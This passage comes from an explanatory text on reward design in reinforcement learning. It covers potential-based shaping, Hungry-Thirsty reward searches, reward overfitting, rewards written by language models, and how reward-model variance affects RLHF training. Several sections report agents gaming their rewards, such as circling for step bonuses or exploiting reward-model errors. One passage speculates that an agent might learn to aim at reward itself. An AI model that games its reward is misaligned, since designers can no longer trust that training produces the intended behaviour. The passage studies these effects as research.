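The expression in brackets is exact potential-based shaping. The robot also received the remainder, a direct reward equal to 1 per cent of the potential. This reward can change the optimal policy, but its effect is weak unless the weight is very large.

### The agent's own estimates as a potential

A designer may not know enough about a task to write a potential. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) uses the agent's current value estimates instead. The potential of a state is its highest estimated Q-value multiplied by a constant η, so the potential changes as the agent learns.

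They tested the method with deep Q-networks on 40 Atari games. Scores rose by more than 10 per cent in 21 games and more than doubled in five, but fell in six. The median score rose from 45 to 60 per cent of the human level, with the best overall results when η was about 2. For the comparison of individual games, they ran each of six values of η five times and then picked the best. This procedure would produce some gains by chance, so the six losses are stronger evidence that the method can lower scores.

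The convergence proof covers a much narrower range. For exact updates to a table of Q-values, η must lie between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). At the Atari agents' discount factor of 0.99, the upper limit is 0.005, about 400 times smaller than the value that worked best. Adamczyk and colleagues also found values above the limit that worked well in a small grid, so the proof's limit may be stricter than necessary, but the proof doesn't explain the Atari results.

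It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from better guidance. Adamczyk and colleagues proved that, for a simple method that learns state values, their shaping has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing all rewards by 1 + η. With η = 2, this is equivalent to tripling the learning rate and cutting rewards to a third. The match isn't exact in deep Q-learning, where shaping also affects the differences between actions.

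The agent's own estimates contain no outside knowledge, unlike a map of the lava room. Before the agent finds its first reward, a potential made from these estimates can't indicate where the goal is. The method can help an agent use rewards it has already found, but it offers little help with a long chain whose only reward is at the end.

### Old rewards in the agent's memory

Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that a potential may change during learning without altering the optimal policies, provided the reward uses the old state's potential at the time the agent leaves it and the new state's potential at the time the agent arrives. A changing potential creates a further problem for methods such as deep Q-learning, which store past moves and train on them repeatedly. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) examines whether Devlin and Kudenko's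 result still holds when stored data is reused.

Suppose every state had a potential of 0 when the agent made its moves, and training has since raised all the potentials to 10. With γ = 0.99, a designer has three choices for the shaping reward of a stored move:

| Treatment of the stored move | Shaping reward | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original reward | 0 | Correct for the original episode, but old and new moves follow different rules |
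| Recalculate both potentials | −0.1 | Valid shaping under the current potential, but the rewards change at every revision |
| Recalculate only the new state's potential | 9.9 | The bonuses no longer cancel |

The third choice is an error, since every stored move would earn 9.9 regardless of direction. The first two are defensible, but under both the network has to learn values that keep shifting. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study of which works better. One compromise is to change the potential only at set intervals and discard the older data or give it less weight, which wastes some of it. PPO avoids the storage problem because it trains on fresh data, although its critic still has to learn values that shift as the potential changes.

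*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), by Müller and Kudenko, describes learning a potential from the preferences of a model that processes images and text. The method revises the potential throughout training and recalculates the stored rewards. Müller and Kudenko cite the 2012 theorem to support their claim that the optimal policies stay the same. Bahrpeyma objects that their description doesn't make clear which of two ways they recalculate the rewards, and that the theorem doesn't directly cover either. The claim is therefore unproved, though it may still be true.

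Normalisation can interfere with the guarantee even when the potential is fixed. Many training programs, including the one used in the lava study, divide rewards by a running measure of their size. If a step to a higher potential earns 3 and the divisor then doubles before the agent steps back, the penalty is only 1.5, so the agent gains 1.5 from the round trip. The effect should shrink as the divisor settles. Bahrpeyma recommends tracking the task reward and the shaping reward separately, and in some cases normalising them separately.

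### Simplifying a reward to inspect it

Reward functions with the same optimal policy can also differ in how easy they are to check for mistakes. Rewards learned from human feedback are often hard to check because their values show no clear pattern. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) search for a potential that makes such a reward as simple as possible, for example by bringing most of its values close to zero. In a 10 × 10 grid, they started with a reward of 1 at the goal and obscured it with several kinds of shaping, including random potentials. Their method recovered something close to the original each time.

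When they applied the method to rewards learned from demonstrations or comparisons, the results stayed noisy. Potential-based shaping can't account for this noise, so the learned rewards probably contained real errors, which the method helped expose.

Jenner and Gleave warn that an agent trained on the original reward may behave differently from one trained on the simplified version, because shaping can make the optimal policy easier or harder to find. In the lava room, the task reward would simplify to the same picture with either distance potential or with none, although agents learned faster with the shortest-path potential.

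## Hungry-Thirsty and rewards tuned by trial and error

Every training reward in the lava room was the task reward plus an added term. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, dropped that restriction and searched thousands of reward functions for the one that trained the best agent, whether or not it resembled the designer's own measure of success. Later experiments in the same small world showed that a reward chosen this way may work for one learner and fail for another.

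### An agent that must drink before it can eat

The Hungry-Thirsty world is a 6 × 6 grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. Food is in one corner and water in another, and both stay there for the agent's life of 75,000 steps. The agent can move, eat or drink. Eating leaves it not hungry for one step. Drinking leaves it not thirsty, but at each later step thirst returns with probability 0.1, and a thirsty agent can't eat. The designer counts the steps on which the agent is not hungry, so drinking does not itself add to the count.

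A reward function here consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Singh and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 3,240 such functions with γ = 0.99 and initial Q-values close to zero. This one produced the most fed steps:

| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, but thirsty | 1.0 |
| Neither | 0.5 |

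A reward that copied the designer's count, giving a positive number for fed steps and 0 for all others, did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suggest that the small negative rewards help because they make the initial Q-values optimistic, as the step penalty did in the chain of states.

The best reward is also 0.04 lower per step when the hungry agent is thirsty. Drinking therefore raises the reward immediately, long before the meal it makes possible. Every reward that beat the best hunger-only reward had such a thirst penalty, but only a narrow range of penalties worked. When the reward for not being thirsty was too high, the agent spent its time drinking and ate too rarely.

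*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes a second world where the agent can open two boxes. The boxes contain food only in the second half of the agent's life, so opening them has no value at first. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave slightly more reward when a box was half open than in other states where the agent was hungry. Agents trained on it practised opening boxes for 10,000 steps without a meal, and could eat as soon as the food appeared.

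### The optimal reward problem

Singh and colleagues turned this search into a general problem. Given an agent A, an environment M and a set of candidate rewards, the designer should choose

R* = the reward R that maximises E[U(h)],

where U is the designer's measure and h is the history of everything that happens while agent A learns from R in M. The learner is part of the definition, so a different agent in the same environment can have a different optimal reward.

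*Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes two roles that reinforcement learning usually gives to one function. The designer's reward *evaluates* behaviour, and the agent's reward *guides* it. The optimal agent reward is the candidate that produces the best behaviour as judged by the designer's reward. If the designer's reward is itself a candidate, the optimal reward can't do worse than it. For an agent without limits, the optimal reward can't do better either, because such an agent would already get the most out of the designer's reward.

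Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this with a simulated bird that looks for a worm at the ends of three corridors. The bird plans a fixed number of moves ahead. If the worm is further away than that, all moves look equally good to the bird, so it wanders. They added a bonus for actions that the bird had not taken recently from its current square. With no planning, the bonus made no difference, and with a depth of eight or more, which covers the whole world, the designer's reward was already as good as any other. At depths in between, the bonus helped greatly, sometimes at least as much as planning two moves further ahead.

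In another version, the bird couldn't see the worm until it reached the worm's location, and it had no memory of where it had looked. With the designer's reward alone, it ate about once in 116,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate once in 167. With the best reward found, it ate once in 13 steps. A bird that kept track of where it had searched ate once in 9. The best reward weighted the bonus for actions the bird hadn't taken recently nearly seven times as heavily as eating.

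Potential-based shaping must preserve the optimal policy, so it would not have allowed such a reward for every task. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis point out that the best reward for a limited agent often leads to different behaviour from what the designer's reward would eventually produce. They also prove that a reward whose value can be set separately for every observation and action can make up for an arbitrarily bad model of the environment in a planning agent. Because such a reward corrects for one agent's errors, it could mislead an agent with an accurate model.

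Searching for such a reward takes computation that the agent could otherwise use for planning. Bratman and colleagues therefore compared agents under the same limit on computing time per decision. Agents that spent part of their time improving their own reward outperformed agents that spent all of it on planning, in small grid worlds and in the board game Othello.

### A reward that suits one learner

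Most designers try a reward, watch the agent and adjust the numbers, rather than searching systematically. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, by Booth, Knox and colleagues, reports a survey of 24 experts, 92 per cent of whom had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. Booth and colleagues also investigated whether this process can *overfit* a reward, much as a statistical model can fit its training data and fail on new data.

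Suppose reward A leads to 100 fed steps with one algorithm and 20 with another, while reward B leads to 80 and 70. A designer who tests only the first algorithm will choose A, although B has the higher average across the two. In the paper's definition, a reward is overfit to a particular combination of algorithm, settings and environment if another reward does worse with that combination but better across the wider range of combinations.

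They tested 5,196 rewards in a version of Hungry-Thirsty with 200-step episodes. For each reward and each setting of the discount factor or learning rate, they trained ten Q-learning agents for 2,000 episodes and counted the fed steps over all of training. They also compared Q-learning with three deep-learning algorithms: PPO, A2C (another actor-critic method) and DDQN (a variant of deep Q-learning). In this comparison, they trained agents for 5,000 episodes on each of 107 rewards written by experts.

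The table gives the rank correlation between the results. A value of 1 means two learners rank the rewards in the same order, 0 means the orders are unrelated, and −1 means they are reversed.

| Learners compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, γ = 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Q-learning, learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |
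| PPO and A2C | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 |
| PPO and DDQN | −0.04 |
| A2C and DDQN | −0.01 |
| A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | −0.06 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.07 means that the two learners' rankings agree on about 54 per cent of pairs of rewards, barely more than the 50 per cent expected by chance. Some of the disagreement must be noise, since each score averages only ten runs and even two rankings from the same learner would differ somewhat. Repeated tests of single rewards are better evidence. One reward gave −1 in every state except the best one, where it gave 0.1. Over 1,000 further runs, it led to about 94,000 fed steps at γ = 0.8 but only about 13,000 at γ = 0.99. This is probably because never eating has a value of −5 at the lower discount factor and −100 at the higher one, so Q-values that start near zero take much longer to settle at the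 higher one.

Another reward averaged 232,055 fed steps with DDQN and 107 with A2C over the first ten runs. Booth and colleagues had selected it for this contrast. In 30 new runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, a smaller difference but still large and statistically significant.

The best reward also changed with the settings. At γ = 0.99 it was −0.05 for both hungry states and 0.5 for both fed ones, with no thirst penalty. Singh and colleagues found that a thirst penalty of 0.04 was best at the same discount factor, but their agents learned in one long run instead of many short episodes. At γ = 0.5 the best reward was −1 for both hungry states, 0 for fed and thirsty, and 1 for fed and not thirsty. Changing the discount factor can also change which policy is optimal, so the comparisons between discount factors mix two effects. The comparisons between learning rates don't have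 this problem, and the correlation there was just as low.

Overfitted rewards also distort comparisons between algorithms. Suppose researchers tune a reward while developing a new algorithm, then remove one of the algorithm's components and find that performance drops. The component may be useful, or the reward may just suit the version that includes it. Booth and colleagues raise a similar doubt about Sowerby and colleagues' search for fast-learning rewards. That search mostly tested a single Q-learning algorithm with fixed settings, so the rewards it found may not produce fast learning with other algorithms or settings.

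### Thirty experts and four numbers

Booth and colleagues recruited 30 people with research experience or thorough coursework in reinforcement learning and watched them design rewards. The participants were 17 doctoral students, one postdoctoral researcher, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates, from four US research universities. Each had an hour to choose the four reward numbers, an algorithm and its settings, and to train at least three agents while thinking aloud. Each received $40, plus $10 if their final agent was among the ten best. The first 12 worked on the 6 × 6 grid and struggled, so the other 18 used a 4 × 4 grid.

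Every available algorithm could learn from the plain count of fed steps. Even so, 97 per cent of the participants shaped the reward, and they tried 4.1 different rewards on average.

Booth and colleagues then checked whether the right behaviour was optimal under each submitted reward. They used value iteration, which involves no trial-and-error learning, to compute a nearly optimal policy for each reward, and compared its number of fed steps with that of a policy computed from the plain count. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. More than half of the experts had therefore written a reward that changed the optimal policy for at least some layouts.

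One of the failed rewards gave −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 when only one need was met, and 1 when both were. This reward can favor never eating when the food is far from the water, even though its value for each state looks sensible. In the 4 × 4 grid the two can be 9 steps apart, and the agent often becomes thirsty on the way to the food. If it turns back whenever that happens, an average trip has about 6 steps out at 0.5, 4 steps with both needs met at 1, and 6 steps back at −0.05. That comes to 0.41 per step. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns between 0.45 and 0.5 per step and never eats. When the food is only 3 steps away, the trips earn 0.67 per step, so eating is best.

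The interviews showed how such mistakes arise. In 83 per cent of the sessions, the participant ranked the states by how good they were and gave each a number to match. Only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up over time or how often the agent would be in each state. The bicycle's designers made a similar mistake when they rewarded each approach to the goal without considering a whole lap.

Booth and colleagues also report that, of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68 per cent) overfitted their rewards. One of them rejected a reward that led to 138,092 fed steps with DDQN and submitted one that led to 1,031.

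This figure depends on a loose criterion for overfitting. Booth and colleagues retested all of each participant's rewards with standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C instead of the participant's own algorithm. They counted a reward as overfit if, with any of the three, a reward the participant had rejected beat it by 20,000 fed steps out of a million training steps. But participants were asked to train the best agent with an algorithm of their choice, so a reward that suited only that algorithm was a reasonable answer. The finding about invalid rewards doesn't depend on this criterion, though it comes from one small world.

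They advise defining the reward twice. The first definition states the task and stays fixed, and researchers use it to judge every agent. The second is the reward used in training. It is a setting of the learning algorithm, like the learning rate, so the designer may tune it freely and should retune it when the algorithm changes. Under this rule, a designer never reports the training reward as evidence of success.

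### Checking a reward before training

Researchers found the mistakes in Hungry-Thirsty by computing optimal policies, which is infeasible for a task such as driving. In 2021 W. Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed eight simple checks for published driving rewards. Six of them look for unsafe shaping, loopholes that an agent could learn to exploit, missing terms, redundant terms, trial-and-error tuning, and incomplete descriptions of the problem. The other two test whether the reward ranks pairs of trips as people would and how much risk it allows. Booth and colleagues cite the accompanying survey, in which all the published rewards came from trial and error.

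The last two checks need only arithmetic. Suppose a car earns 1 point per metre on a trip of 1,000 metres and loses 100 for a crash, which ends the trip. Without discounting, a safe trip earns 1,000, staying parked earns 0, and crashing halfway earns 400. Crashing halfway scores higher than staying parked, so the reward function fails the first of these two checks.

A designer might raise the crash penalty to 10,000, so that a crash halfway earns −9,500. To find the risk that this reward accepts, let p be the chance of a safe trip and look for the value at which driving and parking are equally good:

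1,000p − 9,500(1 − p) = 0, so p ≈ 0.905.

The reward still favours driving over parking for a car that crashes on one trip in eleven. The penalty would have to be about a billion for the reward to favour parking whenever the car crashes more than once in a million trips.

That number correctly reflects the designer's preference, but training on it would probably produce a very poor driver. An agent crashes often early in training, so it would learn to stay parked, like the car in Mountain Car that learned to leave its engine off. The checks therefore apply to the reward used to evaluate the agent, and the designer may still want a milder reward for training.

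### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now write reward functions as code, and they make some of the same mistakes. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a task description, had it write a reward function, and trained an agent on that reward with PPO. Their main tasks came from MiniGrid, the collection that includes the lava room. In one of them, DoorKey, the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal.

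They found two common kinds of failure. In the first, a small reward at every step outweighed the reward for the task. In one DoorKey run, the generated code gave a reward of 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent walked in circles, succeeding about 5 per cent of the time. At γ = 0.99, circling with three steps forward for every turn yields a discounted return of about 1.5 from this bonus alone, while a 25-move trip to the goal yields about 1 in total, so the optimal policy had probably changed. The second was a misunderstanding of the environment, such as taking the number that means "turn left" for a compass direction. A third kind, bonuses too small to matter, was rarer.

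To repair these rewards, Wang and colleagues trained an agent on each one for 500 episodes and applied simple rules. An average shaped reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20 per cent suggested that the agent was collecting bonuses without doing the task. If both were below 0.1, the shaping was probably too weak. The language model received its old code, the results and the warnings, and wrote a new version, up to three times. The final agent then trained for 3,000 episodes. Average success rates over ten runs were:

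| Task | Task reward only | First version | After diagnosis | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

On the last two tasks, agents did best with no shaping. On DoorKey, success rates depended far more on which reward the model wrote than on the random seed used in training. The standard deviation was 0.3 percentage points across seeds with one fixed reward, and 47.5 points across ten generated rewards with one fixed seed.

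The table makes the diagnosis look more useful than it was, because the prompts for the later versions also contained general advice about common failures. When the prompts contained only the results, the revised rewards reached 68.6 per cent on DoorKey and 11.5 per cent on KeyCorridor. With the general advice added but no specific warnings, they reached 87.6 and 70.7 per cent.

Wang and colleagues then gave three language models the advice and a full description of the environment from the start, and compared each model's first and revised rewards on both tasks. Claude Opus 5 improved from 84.2 to 99.9 per cent on KeyCorridor, while Haiku fell from 52.1 to 46.5. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A simpler procedure with the same number of calls had higher averages than diagnosis on both tasks. It wrote two candidates, kept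 the better one and revised it twice without warnings. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from telling the model beforehand which mistakes to avoid, and from testing more than one reward.

The rules can also make a reward function worse. Simulated running tasks have no success condition, so the success rate was always zero while the reward was high. This triggered the warning about collecting bonuses in every round, and the model kept removing useful terms. All the agents trained with PPO, so the repaired rewards may also be overfit to PPO in Booth and colleagues' sense.

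Another safeguard is to limit what the language model's output can do. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) propose that the model divide the task into subgoals and score, from 0 to 1, how close the agent is to the current one, instead of writing a reward. The score is used only as a potential, so by the theorem from the bicycle section, even wrong scores should leave the optimal policy unchanged. But they acknowledge that a bad potential "can slow learning arbitrarily".

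The paper's formula doesn't quite provide the guarantee. The bonus is γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g), where g is the current subgoal. Suppose the agent picks up the key, and the score for "get the key" reaches 1. The subgoal then changes to "open the door", which has a score of 0.2. The next bonus subtracts 0.2 when it should subtract 1, so the agent keeps about 0.8 for finishing the subgoal. If the language model had listed a useless subgoal, the agent would gain from completing that too. Using the new subgoal's score in the first term would fix this.

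The scheme also needs Grześ's rule that the potential is zero at the end of an episode. Hounwanou and colleagues checked their result on a three-state problem, and their figures show that the final state kept its potential. None of the four potentials they tried changed the best policy, but a potential that is wrongly high in a bad final state could.

No one yet knows whether such scores speed up learning. Hounwanou and colleagues turned shaping off in their only training runs because scoring every step on their computer would have taken weeks.

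### Two views of what a reward is

In their standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise designers to use the reward to tell the agent what to achieve, not how to achieve it. On this view, a reward states the goal, and it is wrong if its optimal policy is wrong. Booth and colleagues note that Sutton and Barto depart from their own advice when they give one of their agents a bonus for exploration. The advice also works poorly in Hungry-Thirsty, where the reward that stated the goal exactly was among the worse ones to learn from.

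Defenders can answer that the problem lies in the learning algorithm, and that a better one would need no thirst penalty. The results on agents without limits support this. A reward based on the goal itself also stays correct as the algorithm improves, but one that compensates for a weakness may become harmful once the weakness is gone.

On the other view, a reward is a training signal and can be judged only by the agent it produces. The optimal reward problem formalises this. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, went further in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, arguing that we shouldn't assume a trained agent wants reward or pursues whatever would maximise it. He points out that in a policy-gradient method, the reward determines how strongly training reinforces the actions the agent has just taken. An action the agent never tries isn't reinforced, however high its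 reward would have been. The trained network also needn't contain any representation of reward, and it acts the same way when nobody computes the reward.

Many agents in the earlier cases fit this description. The car that left its engine off had never received the reward for reaching the hilltop, so the reward did not affect its behaviour.

One reply is that some agents do optimise reward literally. Sorg and colleagues' bird computes its next move from its reward function, so changing the function changes its behaviour at once. Turner's argument concerns methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, which don't plan in this way. Another reply accepts that the network may not represent reward, but holds that training still selects for behaviour that earns it. The boat in CoastRunners circled because circling scored more, and whether its network represented the score made little difference to the race.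 With more exploration and longer training, the highest-scoring behaviour better predicts what the agent will do. An agent that understood how its training works might learn to aim at the reward itself, since doing so would earn more of it.

Treating reward as a training signal also has a practical drawback. If designers can judge a reward only by the agent it trains, they can't check it by reading it, and they have to test it again with every new algorithm. For example, the best Hungry-Thirsty reward gives 1.0 when the agent is fed and thirsty, but only 0.5 when it is fed and not thirsty. Someone who read that reward as a goal would conclude that the designer preferred a fed agent to be thirsty.

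Defining the reward twice gives each view its own function, but it requires a task measure that the designer trusts. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on one. In Hungry-Thirsty, the measure is the number of time steps the agent spends fed. No such count exists for a helpful answer or a well-written essay, so designers of language models often train a second model on people's preferences to supply the measure.

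## Accurate reward models that train language models slowly

Designers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks in the right order. But a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still train a language model extremely slowly.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The language model is the policy, which assigns a probability to every possible answer, and a policy-gradient method raises the probability of answers that score well. Most versions also penalise the language model for drifting from its starting point. Without that penalty, the optimal policy is to give the highest-scoring answer every time. A perfectly accurate reward model gives its highest score to the same answer as the true reward does, so both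 have the same optimal policy.

### Two answers to one prompt

Suppose a language model can give only two answers. It gives the better one with probability p, and the reward model scores that answer higher by a gap of Δ. The expected reward is then pΔ plus a constant. If one adjustable number θ sets the log-odds of the better answer, a small increase in θ raises p at the rate p(1 − p). This gives

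gradient = p(1 − p)Δ,

reward variance = p(1 − p)Δ².

The last column below shows how long training takes to raise p to 0.9 with exact gradients. One unit of time is roughly one update at a learning rate of 1.

| Starting p | Gap Δ | Gradient | Reward variance | Time to reach p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.000025 | 1,328 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1,026 |

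The reward model is perfectly accurate in every row. In the last two rows, the language model starts on a plateau, in one case because the scores are too close together and in the other because the language model rarely gives the good answer.

With only two answers, the designer could multiply the rewards by 100 and turn the second row into the first. This may not work with many answers. A reward model whose scores run from −1 to 1 might give 0.50 and 0.51 to the two answers the language model usually writes, and −1 to gibberish it never writes. The scores already fill the whole range, but they barely separate the answers that matter for learning.

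### A perfect ranking that teaches slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that low reward variance always slows training. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3).

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum is ten times longer. The bound holds for both the reward model's own score and the true reward. Training can take much longer than the bound. Between the first two rows of the table, the variance falls by a factor of 10,000 and the minimum grows about 22-fold, but the training time grows 100-fold.

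Razin and colleagues show that the gradient and its higher derivatives are all small, as in the chain of states, so the language model can't leave the plateau quickly. A small gradient alone wouldn't prove this, since it might grow quickly once training began.

They also proved that accuracy can't make up for low variance. For any starting policy, a given improvement can take arbitrarily long under one perfectly accurate reward model, yet happen fairly quickly under another that ranks almost every pair wrongly. With 1,000 possible answers, the inaccurate model may rank as few as 0.2 per cent of pairs correctly.

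The inaccurate reward model works because it scores one good answer much higher than all the others. It can misrank every pair that doesn't include that answer, which lowers its measured accuracy, and still be correct about the comparisons that drive this improvement. The favoured answer may not be the best one, though, in which case the optimum has changed.

Razin and colleagues stress that accuracy doesn't itself make training slow. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train language models quickly and others slowly. Accuracy is sufficient for a different method, in which the language model writes several answers and the reward model is used to pick one. Only the ranking of the answers affects the choice, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method.

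A third theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the language model being trained. Suppose answers A and B are equally good, and one reward model gives a high score only to A while another gives it only to B. A language model that sometimes writes A and almost never writes B learns quickly from the first reward model and slowly from the second. The reverse is true for a language model that sometimes writes B and almost never writes A. Booth and colleagues found that a reward can suit one learning algorithm and not another, but here the algorithm is the same and only the starting policy differs.

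The proofs assume exact gradients, which nobody can compute for a language model because it has too many possible answers. The comparisons between reward models also assume that the policy has a separate parameter for every answer, whereas in a real language model a change that affects one answer affects many others. The lower bound on training time doesn't need this second assumption.

### Better results from a less accurate reward

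To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a strong existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of Pythia's own answers and answers from other models. They built a sixth by moving the true reward's scores closer together without changing their order.

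| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from Pythia's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned from other models' answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

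All the rewards had the same overall scale, so the differences in variance come from how far each reward separates answers to the same prompt.

The squeezed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on a learned reward model worked better than training on the true reward directly. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's own answers, and 0.94 with the average of variance and accuracy. These correlations rest on a handful of reward models, one of which was built to be accurate and slow, so the exact values mean little.

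The less accurate reward models had only a temporary advantage. As training continued, the true reward levelled off sooner with these models and sometimes fell, because the language model had begun to exploit their errors. The best choice of reward model may therefore depend on how long the designer can train the language model.

In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four publicly available reward models. The best reward model varied from one language model to another. The reward model that was least accurate on a standard benchmark had the highest variance for every language model. It produced the largest gains in the reward it assigned, but not in true reward, because it was inaccurate. The reward models had up to 8 billion parameters and the language models up to 3 billion, so the size of the effects in bigger systems is uncertain.

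### Stuck on a mediocre answer

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, shows that variance at the start of training isn't the only thing that matters. It studies an answer that is better than average but not the best. In one example, the best answer has a reward of 1, the mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1.

Suppose the language model starts out giving the best answer 1 per cent of the time and the mediocre one 30 per cent, with the rest spread over many bad answers. The average reward is −0.44. In their simplified setting, training pushes each answer up in proportion to its probability times how far its reward exceeds the average. This product is 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the best answer and 0.3 × 1.24 = 0.372 for the mediocre one. The mediocre answer gains so much faster that the best answer's probability falls. Once the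 language model gives the mediocre answer almost every time, nearly all its samples earn about 0.8 and the gradient nearly disappears.

This is a plateau and not a local optimum, since any shift towards the best answer would raise the expected reward. But Shang and colleagues proved that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. Wrongly scoring the mediocre answer at −1 avoids the delay, even though this error changes the ranking of answers. An error that preserves the ranking can slow learning, for example by raising a common bad answer to a mediocre score.

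They used this idea to improve the usual accuracy measure. Their version ignores a ranking mistake if the wrongly favoured answer still scores below the language model's average, because training won't make that answer more likely. They tested it on four language models, each trained with 13 reward models. Their measure usually predicted the results better than plain accuracy, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. No accuracy measure yet reliably identifies the best reward model in advance.

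### A penalty that makes scale matter

So far, reward models with the same ranking have had the same optimal policy. The penalty for drifting from the starting model breaks this rule. Designers usually subtract β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formula for the resulting optimum:

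optimal probability of an answer = Z × starting probability × e^(reward/β),

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. As *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) points out, every answer that the starting model could give keeps some probability.

With two possible answers, the optimal policy under the penalty multiplies the starting odds of the better answer by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the gap between their rewards. If the language model starts with a probability of 0.5 of giving the better answer and β is 0.1, the optimal probability is 99.995 per cent for a gap of 1, 73 per cent for a gap of 0.1 and 52 per cent for a gap of 0.01. All three reward models are perfectly accurate, but they have different optimal policies. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) divides the whole objective by the scale of the rewards to show that only the ratio of β to that scale matters.

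A language model that levels off at 52 per cent may therefore have learned everything its objective favours. The designer would have to weaken the penalty or increase the rewards to raise that figure.

Weakening the penalty too far also has a drawback, according to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Suppose one policy is right 99 per cent of the time but always answers the same way, with a KL divergence of 5 from the starting model. Another is right 95 per cent of the time and answers in many different ways, with a divergence of 1. If a correct answer earns 1 and the penalty is β times the divergence, the penalised returns are 0.99 − 5β and 0.95 − β, so the repetitive policy has the higher return whenever β is below 0.01.

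### When every answer scores the same

Many developers now train language models with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that has no critic. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and turns each reward into an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Normalising the rewards within a group removes their scale. If half of a group scores 0.50 and the other half 0.51, the advantages are −1 and 1, exactly as they would be for scores of 0 and 1. In the two-answer example, dividing the gradient p(1 − p)Δ by the standard deviation leaves √(p(1 − p)), which no longer depends on the gap Δ but is still small when the good answer is rare. If the small gap between scores is only noise in the reward model, normalising also gives that noise as much weight as a real difference in quality.

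When all the answers in a group score the same, every advantage is zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward then contributes nothing to the update, leaving only the drift penalty, if there is one. Such ties are common when correct answers are rare. A language model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts gets no correct answer in 98 per cent of groups of 16.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this with 190 mathematics problems that a small language model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. When the model trained on these problems, the advantages vanished and the drift penalty dominated the updates.

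Mixed groups also differ in how strong a training signal they provide. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that, when answers are either right or wrong, the largest possible gradient from the reward grows in proportion to the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is greatest when half of the answers are right. The average size of the advantages is 1 in a group with eight correct answers out of 16, and 0.48 in a group with one.

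### Choosing prompts with mixed results

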